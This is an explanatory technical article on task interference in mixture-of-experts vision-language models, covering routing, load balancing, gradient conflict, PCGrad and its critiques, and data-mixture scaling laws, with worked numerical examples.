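# Task interference in mixture-of-experts vision-language models, and how task-level routing differs from token-level routing

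## Vision-language models, experts and routers

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually train a single set of weights for many tasks, such as captioning photographs, reading the words on a scanned receipt and answering questions about a chart. Sharing weights saves storage, and what the model learns from one task often helps with another. But because every task changes the same weights, training on some tasks can also make the model worse at others, which is called task interference.

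A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits some of its weights into parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small learned function called the router picks a few of them for each input. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues, in which different sub-networks fitted different regions of the input space. Developers of large language models adopted it instead to store many more weights without a proportional rise in computation per token. Whether it also relieves task interference depends on which inputs share an expert.

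### From an image to tokens

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector. An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical method, used in a family of open models from Alibaba. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into feature vectors. A two-layer network, the merger, then compresses each 2×2 square of features into one image token, a vector of the length the language model expects. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 28 × 28 = 784 patches and, after the merger, 196 image tokens.

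These vectors go into the same sequence as the words. In Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, they enter the language model "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Image tokens often far outnumber text tokens. In the 600 image-question pairs that Ge, Li and colleagues ran through Qwen3-VL in *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026), the ratio was 18 to 1, so a token-level router makes most of its choices for image tokens.

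The sequence then passes through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer mixes information across tokens, so the vector for the word "receipt" can include information from the patches that show the receipt. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

Training on several tasks needs little extra machinery, because developers can write every task as text to predict. The image and an instruction go in, and the caption, the transcribed words or the answer is the target. If task $t$ makes up a share $p_t$ of the data and has loss $L_t$, training minimises

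$$L(\theta) = \sum_t p_t\, L_t(\theta)$$

over the shared weights $\theta$. Each update follows a weighted average of the tasks' gradients, and two of these can conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative and a step that helps one task hurts the other. Qwen Team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. It then trained all the weights together on roughly a trillion tokens that mixed text-only data with illustrated documents, object localisation, visual question answering and other material.

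### The MoE layer

In a dense model, every input uses all the weights. An MoE layer usually replaces the feed-forward layer and leaves attention unchanged. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, give two reasons for this choice: feed-forward layers account for much of a transformer's computation, and they are suited to being split because only some of their units respond to any one input.

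Let $x$ be the vector of one token, $E_1, \dots, E_N$ the experts and $s_i$ the score that the router gives expert $i$. The router keeps the set $K$ of the $k$ highest scores, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The gate weights $g_i$ are a softmax over the scores of the chosen experts, so they are all positive and sum to one. In the simplest design, the router is a matrix with one row per expert, and each expert's score is the inner product of its row with $x$.

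Take four experts, top-2 routing and the token $x = (1, 2)$. The router rows and expert outputs below are invented for the example.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Gate weight | Expert output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.73 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.27 | (4, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0 | none |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Since $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, their gate weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. The output is 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (4, −1) ≈ (1.81, 1.92), which the block adds to the token's original vector. Experts 2 and 4 do not process this token and receive no gradient from it during training. A second token with the vector (1, 0.4) would have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6, so it would go to experts 3 and 4. Within the layer, the two tokens share only the router and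 expert 3.

Some implementations apply the softmax to all the scores before discarding the low ones, which gives gates of 0.61 and 0.22 in the example. Dividing each gate by their sum restores 0.73 and 0.27. Many models also add one or two shared experts that process every token regardless of the router.

### Active and total parameters

Total parameters are all the weights that a model stores, and active parameters are those that it uses for one token. Li approximates the relation as

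$$n_{\text{active}} \approx n_{\text{other}} + n_{\text{shared}} + \frac{k}{N}\, n_{\text{routed}},$$

where $n_{\text{other}}$ counts the weights of attention and everything else outside the experts, $n_{\text{shared}}$ those of the always-active experts and $n_{\text{routed}}$ those of all the experts that the router can choose. Mixtral 8x7B, a text-only model, is a convenient check. Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, gives it about 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active, with two of eight experts in use and no shared expert. Both figures fit if the experts hold about 45.3 billion weights and the rest of the model 1.7 billion, since a quarter of 45.3 plus 1.7 is 13. The "8x7B" in the name is misleading: only the feed-forward layers exist eight times over.

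The saving is in computation. All 47 billion weights must still sit in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

### Keeping the experts in use

The formula allows a router to send every token to the same two experts. Training can encourage this, because an expert that is slightly better early on receives more tokens, learns more from them and becomes an even better choice. Li notes that unpopular experts may go untrained for a long time while popular ones overflow. Uneven load also bears directly on task interference because, according to Mu and Lin, it keeps conflicting knowledge from the training data together in a few experts. It can slow computation too, since experts often run on different processors and the layer can't finish until the busiest one does.

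The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that developers add to the training objective. A common form is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to expert $i$ in a batch, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With four experts in equal use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25, and the sum multiplied by $N$ is 1. If two experts split all the tokens and all the probability between them, it is 2. The counts $f_i$ come from a hard choice and have no useful gradient, so the loss works through the probabilities $P_i$ and lowers those of the busy experts.

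Qwen3-VL's developers used a loss of this type. In Kimi-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each expert instead has a bias that rises when the expert is underused and falls when it is overused. The bias affects which experts the router selects but not their gate weights.

An even load across experts does not prove that they divide the work usefully. In Kimi-VL, Ge and colleagues found that 144 of 1,664 experts processed image tokens almost exclusively. When they removed the learned load-balancing bias, the number fell to 53 and the model's behaviour did not change, so much of the apparent specialisation in vision was a by-product of balancing.

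### LoRA experts

Adding full-size experts to an existing model is expensive. A cheaper kind builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. An addition of rank 8 needs a $B$ of 4,096 × 8 and an $A$ of 8 × 4,096, together 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A layer with LoRA experts has several such pairs and a router over them:

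$$y = Wx + \sum_{i \in K} g_i\, B_i A_i x.$$

Four experts of rank 8 add about 1.6% to this matrix's parameter count. Every input still passes through the frozen $W$, so the router can separate tasks only through the experts. Freezing $W$ also preserves what it has already learned, which matters when the model is trained on tasks one at a time.

### Joint and sequential training

In joint training the model sees all tasks mixed together. In sequential training it learns one task after another, without full access to the earlier data, and its performance on the earlier tasks often drops. That drop is forgetting. The standard measure is backward transfer (BWT), the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of training. With $T$ tasks, and $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$,

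$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

Suppose a model first learns to read text in images and reaches 80% accuracy. It then trains on medical questions, reaching 74% on those but falling to 68% on reading. BWT is 68 − 80 = −12 points, where the negative sign indicates forgetting. Now suppose that joint training on both tasks gives 77% on reading. The 3-point drop from the single-task result of 80% is task interference rather than forgetting, because neither task came first. BWT needs to be reported with accuracy on the new task, because a model that learned nothing from the medical data would have a BWT of 0, which indicates no forgetting.

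*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) adapted Kimi-VL to mathematical, medical and remote-sensing data in sequence. Training all the weights gave a mean accuracy of 47.4% at the end of the sequence. Training only the experts that a selection method had matched to each domain gave 48.0%, and training the same number of randomly chosen experts gave 45.0%. The selected experts' lead over full training is small, and final accuracies cannot separate forgetting from how well the model initially learned each domain.

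### MoE layers in current models

Ge and colleagues call MoE language models standard in open vision-language models. Developers' reports support this most clearly for large models. Qwen3-VL comes in four dense sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and two MoE sizes, the larger with 22 of 235 billion parameters active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists four dense models, up to 31 billion parameters, and one MoE model. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a dense model for use on personal devices. Above that size, MoE layers are common. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main network and activates 8 billion per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is even larger.

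| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

All these MoE models choose experts token by token, but their developers disagree about how much to fix in advance. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 reserved separate experts for text and for images. Its successor, described in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), opened one pool of experts to every kind of input. Baidu reports that the experts still specialised, and more by task than by modality. The Youtu Foundation Model Team's *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) combines the two approaches. It has 128 routed experts open to all tokens and two always-active experts, one for text and one for images, because a single shared path could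 cause interference between the two.

These designs separate text from images, but two tasks that both use images, such as captioning and reading a receipt, can still interfere with each other. This leaves open which tasks should share which weights, and whether a router should select the weights token by token or a developer who knows the task should assign them.

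## How tasks interfere when they share weights

### Two gradients on the same weights

The gradient of a task's loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. When two tasks share weights, the optimiser adds their gradients and takes one step for both. In a model with only two shared weights, task A's gradient at some step might be (3, 1) and task B's (−2, 2). Lowering the second weight would then help both tasks, but lowering the first would help A and hurt B.

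The inner product of the gradients is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. Dividing it by their lengths, √10 and √8, gives a cosine of about −0.45, so the gradients conflict. For a small step, the change in a task's loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are:

| Gradient the step follows | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −1.0 | +0.4 |
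| B alone | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| A + B | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The joint step still improves both tasks, but it lowers their losses by only 0.6 and 0.4, while each task's own gradient would have lowered them by 1.0 and 0.8.

That depends on the lengths of the gradients. If B's loss were multiplied by three, its gradient would be (−6, 6) and the sum would be (−3, 7). The joint step would then lower B's loss by 6.0 and raise A's by 0.2, although the cosine would still be −0.45.

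Gradient conflict also differs from task interference, which is a worse result at the end of training. The gradients of two tasks can conflict during training, and the model can still reach weights that suit both tasks. If no such weights exist, training on the sum of the losses converges where the two gradients cancel, and the cosine between them there is −1 however mild the trade-off is. A negative cosine late in training therefore shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is.

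### Measuring one task's effect on another

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, built a measure of interference on this reasoning. They worked with Uni-Perceiver, a model that handles image, video and text tasks with one set of weights. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be batches of data from tasks $i$ and $j$. The effect of task $j$ on task $i$ is the fall in task $i$'s loss after a step of fixed length $\lambda$ along task $j$'s gradient:

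$$\Delta_j L_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\left[L_i(x_i;\theta) - L_i\left(x_i;\ \theta - \lambda \frac{\nabla L_j(x_j)}{\lVert\nabla L_j(x_j)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The interference measure divides this by the fall that task $i$'s own gradient would bring, and averages the ratio over batches of task $i$:

$$I(j \to i) = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\Delta_j L_i}{\Delta_i L_i}\right).$$

A value of 1 means a step for task $j$ helps task $i$ as much as a step for task $i$ does, and a negative value means a step for task $j$ harms task $i$. With a single batch per task, the measure is approximately the cosine, which is −0.45 in the example above. With many batches, it can be well above 1 or well below −1, because gradients also differ between batches of the same task, and a step on one batch of photographs may barely improve performance on the next.

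Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 batches each for image classification, captioning and masked language modelling, in which the model fills in hidden words of a text. They recorded the gradients in the feed-forward layers of the 4th and 12th blocks of a pretrained tiny version of the model.

| Task affected | Task the step is for | 4th block | 12th block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Captioning | 1.29 | −2.45 |
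| Image classification | Masked language modelling | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| Masked language modelling | Captioning | 0.68 | −1.05 |
| Masked language modelling | Image classification | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Captioning | Image classification | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Captioning | Masked language modelling | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Captioning helps image classification in the 4th block and harms it in the 12th, while masked language modelling harms it in both blocks. Captioning has large effects on the other two tasks, which have almost no effect on it. Tasks generally help each other more in early layers than in late ones, where their different training objectives matter more.

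These numbers describe single small steps in one small model. Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect on finished models, comparing the fully shared model with a variant in which each task had its own weights. Both served as baselines for several kinds of router. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, was 68.3% with shared weights and 73.5% with separate ones. The captioning score rose from 18.2 to 20.4, and perplexity on masked text, where lower is better, fell from 5.86 to 4.48. Separate weights also raised accuracy on the training data, so the shared model's problem was not overfitting. But the variant with separate weights had more weights in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing conflicts and how much from the added capacity.

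Interference is not necessarily worst in the late layers of every model. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) found that bypassing certain layers in trained vision-language models improved performance on some tasks, and that these layers differed between models even for the same task. A layer may hurt a task for reasons other than training on other tasks, so the finding is only indirect evidence of interference, but it is a reason not to generalise from two blocks of Uni-Perceiver.

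### Limited capacity, unequal data and different outputs

Conflicting gradients do lasting harm only if the model cannot serve both tasks at once. For example, if one task depends on an image's brightness and the other on its sharpness, a single shared number cannot hold what both tasks need, but two numbers can. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses this case for linear networks. Tasks compete for capacity when the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, but if the network is wide enough, one set of weights minimises every task's training loss. The result for wide networks also holds for non-linear ones.

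Unequal data and unequal loss scales change how much each task influences the shared weights. A task with ten times as many examples as another contributes ten times as much to the average gradient, unless the developer samples it less often. A task with a larger loss scale also contributes more, as in the example where task B's gradient was tripled. Sampling a small dataset more often can correct an imbalance in data, but the model then trains on the same examples repeatedly.

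Tasks also differ in their output. The models in the previous section write text, but some models also generate images. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests why this could strain shared attention layers: text prediction favours layers that capture abstract relations between symbols, while image generation favours layers that preserve position and fine visual detail. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the conflict directly and found a negative cosine between the two tasks' gradients during joint training on image understanding and image generation. The loss changes predicted from the gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual changes, so in this case the conflict did cause harm, at least over short steps.

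Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found that the kind of output can determine whether one kind of data helps or hinders another. They trained MoE models on text, images and audio, and fitted a coefficient for how much data of one kind adds to the value of another. The coefficient for text's effect on vision was +0.400 when the model had to write text about an image and −0.716 when it had to generate the image, so text data helped the model understand images but hindered it in generating them.

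### Conflicts inside a shared vision encoder

Tasks can interfere in how a model processes images even when it only outputs text. Charts, scanned pages and photographs usually pass through the same vision encoder, though they require different kinds of detail. He, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Mixpert*, tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters whose final training stage mixes many image tasks. They further trained separate copies of the finished model on charts, documents or general images, and each copy improved on the joint model in its own domain. Copies trained on a single domain without the joint stage did much worse than the joint model. Joint training had therefore given the model knowledge that no single domain could supply, but had also limited its performance in each domain.

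Mixpert, which He and colleagues built on this result, shares the early encoder layers across all images. It has five copies of the last two encoder layers and of the projector, the small network that passes image features to the language model. Each copy trains on one type of image: charts, documents, mathematics, text recognition or general pictures. A small classifier uses the features from the shared layers to select one copy for the whole image, with an accuracy of 89% to 95% depending on the type. If the classifier's two highest scores are close, the image goes through the original jointly trained layers instead. Mixpert raised accuracy on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, from 78.8% to 79.4%, and the score on OCRBench, which tests text recognition, from 701 to 732.

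To find where in the model the tasks conflicted, He and colleagues varied how much of it they split into separate copies, and manually chose the right copy for each benchmark.

| Parts with separate copies | Added parameters | ChartQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.8 | 701 |
| Projector | 0.09 billion | 79.1 | 718 |
| Projector and last 2 encoder layers | 0.24 billion | 79.5 | 735 |
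| Projector and all 27 encoder layers | 2.14 billion | 80.0 | 758 |
| Projector, encoder and language model | 37.41 billion | 80.3 | 769 |

Splitting the projector and the last two layers gives more than half of the gain from splitting the whole encoder, which is consistent with the late-layer conflicts in Uni-Perceiver. Splitting the language model as well adds another 35 billion parameters but little further gain.

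Extra training does not explain the result. When He and colleagues trained the same final layers further on all the data together, the model scored 78.7% on ChartQA and 694 on OCRBench, slightly below the original model. A change in how much weight each task has in training is harder to exclude, because splitting the layers means the chart layers are trained only on charts. The gains could come from removing conflict between tasks, or from correcting a data mixture that had given each domain too little weight in the layers it used.

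### Gradient surgery

If conflicting gradients cause interference, then removing the conflict from the gradients should reduce it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed to do this with a method called PCGrad. Whenever two gradients have a negative inner product, the method removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\, g_B.$$

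In the example at the start of this section, A = (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), which is at right angles to the original B = (−2, 2), and B becomes (−0.8, 2.4), which is at right angles to the original A. The sum is now (1.2, 4.4), and a step of size 0.1 lowers the losses by 0.80 and 0.64 instead of 0.60 and 0.40.

Yu and colleagues expected conflicting gradients to do damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves strongly. Conflict alone is not harmful, in their view, because the sum of the gradients still gives the correct direction for lowering the total loss. Under strong curvature, however, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full step, so the step helps the dominant task less than predicted and harms the other task more.

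PCGrad's clearest results came from reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. One network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50, while the same algorithm without PCGrad learned fewer than half in each set. On CIFAR-100, an image classification dataset divided into 20 tasks, a single network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independently trained networks. A routing network, which sends different tasks through different modules, reached 74.7% without PCGrad and 77.5% with PCGrad applied to its shared weights.

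Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on the explanation behind these gains. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several other special optimisers with a plain sum of the losses. No special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum when it was trained with regularisation standard in single-task training, such as dropout and a penalty on large weights. On CelebA, which has 40 tasks of recognising facial attributes, PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On Meta-World, PCGrad's advantage disappeared once the plain sum had better reward scaling, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on the weights. For the set of 50 tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run took more than a week. The plain sum also remained competitive on Cityscapes,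 a dataset of street scenes, even though the loss for estimating depth was about ten times smaller than the loss for labelling objects.

Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights of the task losses from step to step. In the worked example, the sum after surgery, (1.2, 4.4), is exactly 1.4 times A plus 1.5 times B. Most of the apparent improvement comes from taking a longer step, because a plain joint step of the same length would have lowered the losses by 0.87 and 0.58, for almost the same total. With more than two tasks, the implied weights vary randomly because PCGrad processes the tasks in random order, and such noise tends to reduce overfitting.

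Kurin and colleagues tested the role of conflict more directly with GradDrop, an optimiser that randomly discards gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. On CelebA, discarding entries without regard to sign worked about as well, so the benefit there did not depend on detecting conflicts. Without regularisation, most of the methods drove the training loss of every CelebA task close to its minimum, which means the main difficulty was overfitting. The tiny Uni-Perceiver, by contrast, could not fit its training data as well with shared weights as with separate ones.

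Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion by tuning the task weights. Much of their evidence comes from models trained to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and plotted the final loss on one language against the final loss on the other. The points form a curve of the best available trade-offs, and the results of every special multi-task optimiser fell on it. In most runs, the task weights that these optimisers computed barely changed during training.

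The special optimisers did even worse on the pair of French and Romanian, which had 41 million and 0.6 million examples. A fixed split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages on test data, and none of the optimisers found it. Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Picking the learning rate from a coarse grid of three values made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did.

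Later work has qualified this criticism without restoring the original claim. Fixed weights can provably reach every best trade-off if the losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks are not. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* shows that when tasks compete for capacity in a small linear network, fixed weights reach all the trade-offs only under certain conditions. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges this gap but cites several large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat special optimisers. It identifies finding good weights with little compute as the unsolved problem, and its own method searches for them within a single training run. *PiKE* (2025) addresses large-scale training in which gradients conflict little, and adjusts how often each task appears in a batch rather than altering the gradients.

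*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that more gradient conflict went with worse optimisation of the training losses but did not predict how well the model would do on new data. The earlier debate had often conflated these effects on training and generalisation. The finding fits both the negative gradient cosines in jointly trained models and the failure of gradient surgery to improve test results reliably. However, most of the optimiser comparisons used small networks, and none tested a vision-language model of current size.

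### Model size and data sampling

In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When they used the same computation for a model four times as deep instead, with 187 million parameters rather than 120 million, it trained at a similar speed and achieved better results across the whole trade-off curve between the two languages.

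Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, studied the role of size more systematically. They compared a model trained on one language pair with a model trained on several, and measured interference as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{L_{\text{single}} - L_{\text{multi}}}{L_{\text{single}}},$$

where both losses are test losses on the same pair. Negative values mean interference and positive values mean synergy, a benefit from the other languages. One experiment used 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs, which made up 20% of the training data. Interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million, and at 704 million there was clear synergy.

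Interference seems to depend on model size relative to the amount of data. A 176-million-parameter model trained on all the Spanish data showed much the same pattern as a 44-million-parameter model trained on a quarter of it. The similarity of the languages mattered surprisingly little. When Spanish had its full training set, the results were almost the same whether the other language was French or Chinese. Whether the competing data came from one language or fourteen also mattered little, as long as the total amount stayed the same.

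The remaining lever is the share of each task in the training data. Developers often set it with a sampling temperature $T$. If task $t$ has $D_t$ examples, its probability of selection is

$$p_t \propto \left(\frac{D_t}{\sum_u D_u}\right)^{1/T}.$$

If two tasks have 90% and 10% of the data, $T = 1$ keeps those shares, $T = 2$ changes them to 75% and 25%, and $T = 5$ changes them to about 61% and 39%. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) identified unequal data as one source of interference in translation and tried $T = 5$ as a remedy, which much later work copied. Shaham and colleagues found $T = 5$ a poor choice for their two larger models. Values of 1 or 2 were often better for languages with either a lot of data or a little, and they suspect that badly chosen temperatures explain some of the severe interference reported earlier.

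Translation may be a favourable case, since all its tasks take in text and produce text. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same question for different kinds of data, including text, speech, code and images, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. Their models were all dense, and images and speech were converted into sequences of discrete tokens, which the models learned to predict in the same way as words.

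### Interference and under-training

A fair test of interference must account for how much each model has learned from each task. If a single-task model and a two-task model train for the same number of steps, the two-task model trains on half as much data from each task. It may do worse only because it has not finished learning, in which case more training would close the gap. The translation experiments do not fully rule out this explanation. Shaham and colleagues trained their models for at most 100,000 steps with the same batch size, so a multilingual model made fewer passes over the language pair under study than a model trained on that pair alone.

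Aghajanyan and colleagues avoided the problem through their definition. Two modalities compete if a joint model does worse than two separate models that saw the same number of tokens from each modality. For a model with $N$ parameters and datasets of $D_i$ and $D_j$ tokens, they fitted the joint loss as

$$L(N, D_i, D_j) = \frac{L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i + D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

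The average on the right is the mean loss of two models trained separately. The constant $C_{ij}$ represents what the modalities can gain from each other, and the last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where $C_{ij}$ equals the sum of these two terms the competition barrier. When $C_{ij}$ is larger than the sum, joint training gives a lower loss than separate training.

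For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest crossed it. This tested the law on a model more than four times larger than any used in the fit, but only for one pair of modalities, neither of which is vision. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the barrier follows from treating the gain as a constant. If that constant is positive and the competition terms shrink towards zero, the formula implies that every such pair will cooperate at some size, whether or not anyone has observed it.

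The same experiments showed that under-training can easily be mistaken for interference. In one run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while the average loss over speech and text kept falling. Anyone who stopped the run then would have concluded that text was holding speech back. Larger models spent a smaller share of their training on such plateaus.

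Khandelwal and colleagues brought these distinctions to MoE models, in 268 training runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Each layer had 16 experts, of which a token-level router chose two, and one shared expert. Their law treats the number of tokens from a modality separately from the effects of the other modalities, which can change the value of those tokens or take up part of the model's capacity. If we leave aside repeated data, the effective number of tokens for modality $m$ is

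$$D_m^{\text{eff}} = D_m \exp\Big(\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k \to m}\, h_k\Big),$$

where $h_k$ is the share of modality $k$ in the training data and $v_{k \to m}$ is the coefficient for its effect on $m$. For vision's effect on text, the coefficient was −0.558. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens therefore costs the model about as much text performance as removing some 50 billion of the text tokens.

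Under the fitted law, text can still use about 96% of the model in that mixture, but the loss of capacity grows as a modality's share of the data falls. At a share of 10%, the effective size of the model was about 66% of its real size for text and 47% for vision. The resulting penalty shrinks as the model grows under the fitted law, in line with the earlier results on size. Splitting the model into experts did not remove the penalty. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the routing did not separate experts by modality. They suggest that text, images and audio diluted each other's capacity because their tokens went to the same experts.

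## What changes when a dense layer is split into experts

In an MoE layer, a task changes only the experts that process its tokens, so two tasks can conflict only in the experts they share. The split therefore helps more when the router sends the tasks to different experts. If it sends them to the same experts, as Khandelwal and colleagues suspected for text, images and audio, most of the conflict remains.

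### Gradient conflict under routing

Let $g_A^{(m)}$ be task A's gradient on the weights of expert $m$. The gradient on the whole layer consists of these pieces placed end to end, so the inner product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over the $N$ experts:

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \sum_{m=1}^{N} g_A^{(m)} \cdot g_B^{(m)}.$$

If only task A uses expert $m$, then $g_B^{(m)}$ is zero and that expert adds nothing to the sum.

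A simplification turns this into a usable formula. Suppose that each task's gradient points the same way in every expert, and that its length there is proportional to the share of the task's tokens that the expert receives. Then $g_A^{(m)} = r_{A,m}\, d_A$, where $d_A$ is the common direction and $r_{A,m}$ the share, and likewise for task B. The cosine between the two gradients becomes

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{(d_A \cdot d_B)\sum_m r_{A,m}\, r_{B,m}}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert\,\lVert r_A\rVert\,\lVert r_B\rVert} = \cos(d_A, d_B)\,\cos(r_A, r_B).$$

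The factor $\cos(d_A, d_B)$ is the cosine the tasks would have in a dense layer. Routing multiplies it by the cosine between the two lists of shares, which lies between 0 and 1 because shares are never negative.

Take four experts and a dense cosine of −0.50. The router sends 70% of task A's tokens to expert 1 and 10% to each of the others, and 70% of task B's tokens to expert 2 and 10% to each of the others. The inner product of the shares is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16. Each list has a squared length of 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, so the cosine between them is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31 and the gradient cosine is about −0.15. Other shares give other results:

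| Shares of task A | Shares of task B | Cosine of shares | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | −0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.31 | −0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

When two tasks divide their tokens among the experts in the same proportions, splitting the layer does not reduce the conflict, however many experts it has. Load balancing does not prevent this, because the load-balancing loss can be equally low with or without the conflict. If two tasks supply equally many tokens and the router spreads both evenly over four experts, each expert receives a quarter of the load and the cosine stays at −0.50. The shares in the last row of the table also give each expert a quarter of the load, but they remove the conflict entirely.

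Routing also weakens cooperation between tasks. A cosine of +0.50 in the dense layer would shrink to +0.15 with the same shares, so each task would learn less from the other's data. In the 4th block of Uni-Perceiver, a training step for captioning helped image classification, and separating the two tasks completely would have lost that benefit.

The split also does not remove the conflict inside an expert that both tasks use. In expert 1 of the example, the two tasks' gradients still have a cosine of −0.50. If the tasks' gradients are equally long overall, task A's is seven times as long as task B's in that expert. The expert's updates therefore mostly follow task A's gradient, and it performs poorly on the tenth of task B's tokens still routed to it.

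*One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without assuming a common direction. It defines conflict as the negative of the cosine. If the conflict inside any one expert is at most $G$, the conflict in the whole layer is at most $G\cos(u, v)$. Here $u_m$ is task A's routing weight for expert $m$ multiplied by the length of task A's gradient in that expert, and $v_m$ is the same for task B. An expert that receives few of a task's tokens can therefore still affect the bound if those tokens produce large gradients.

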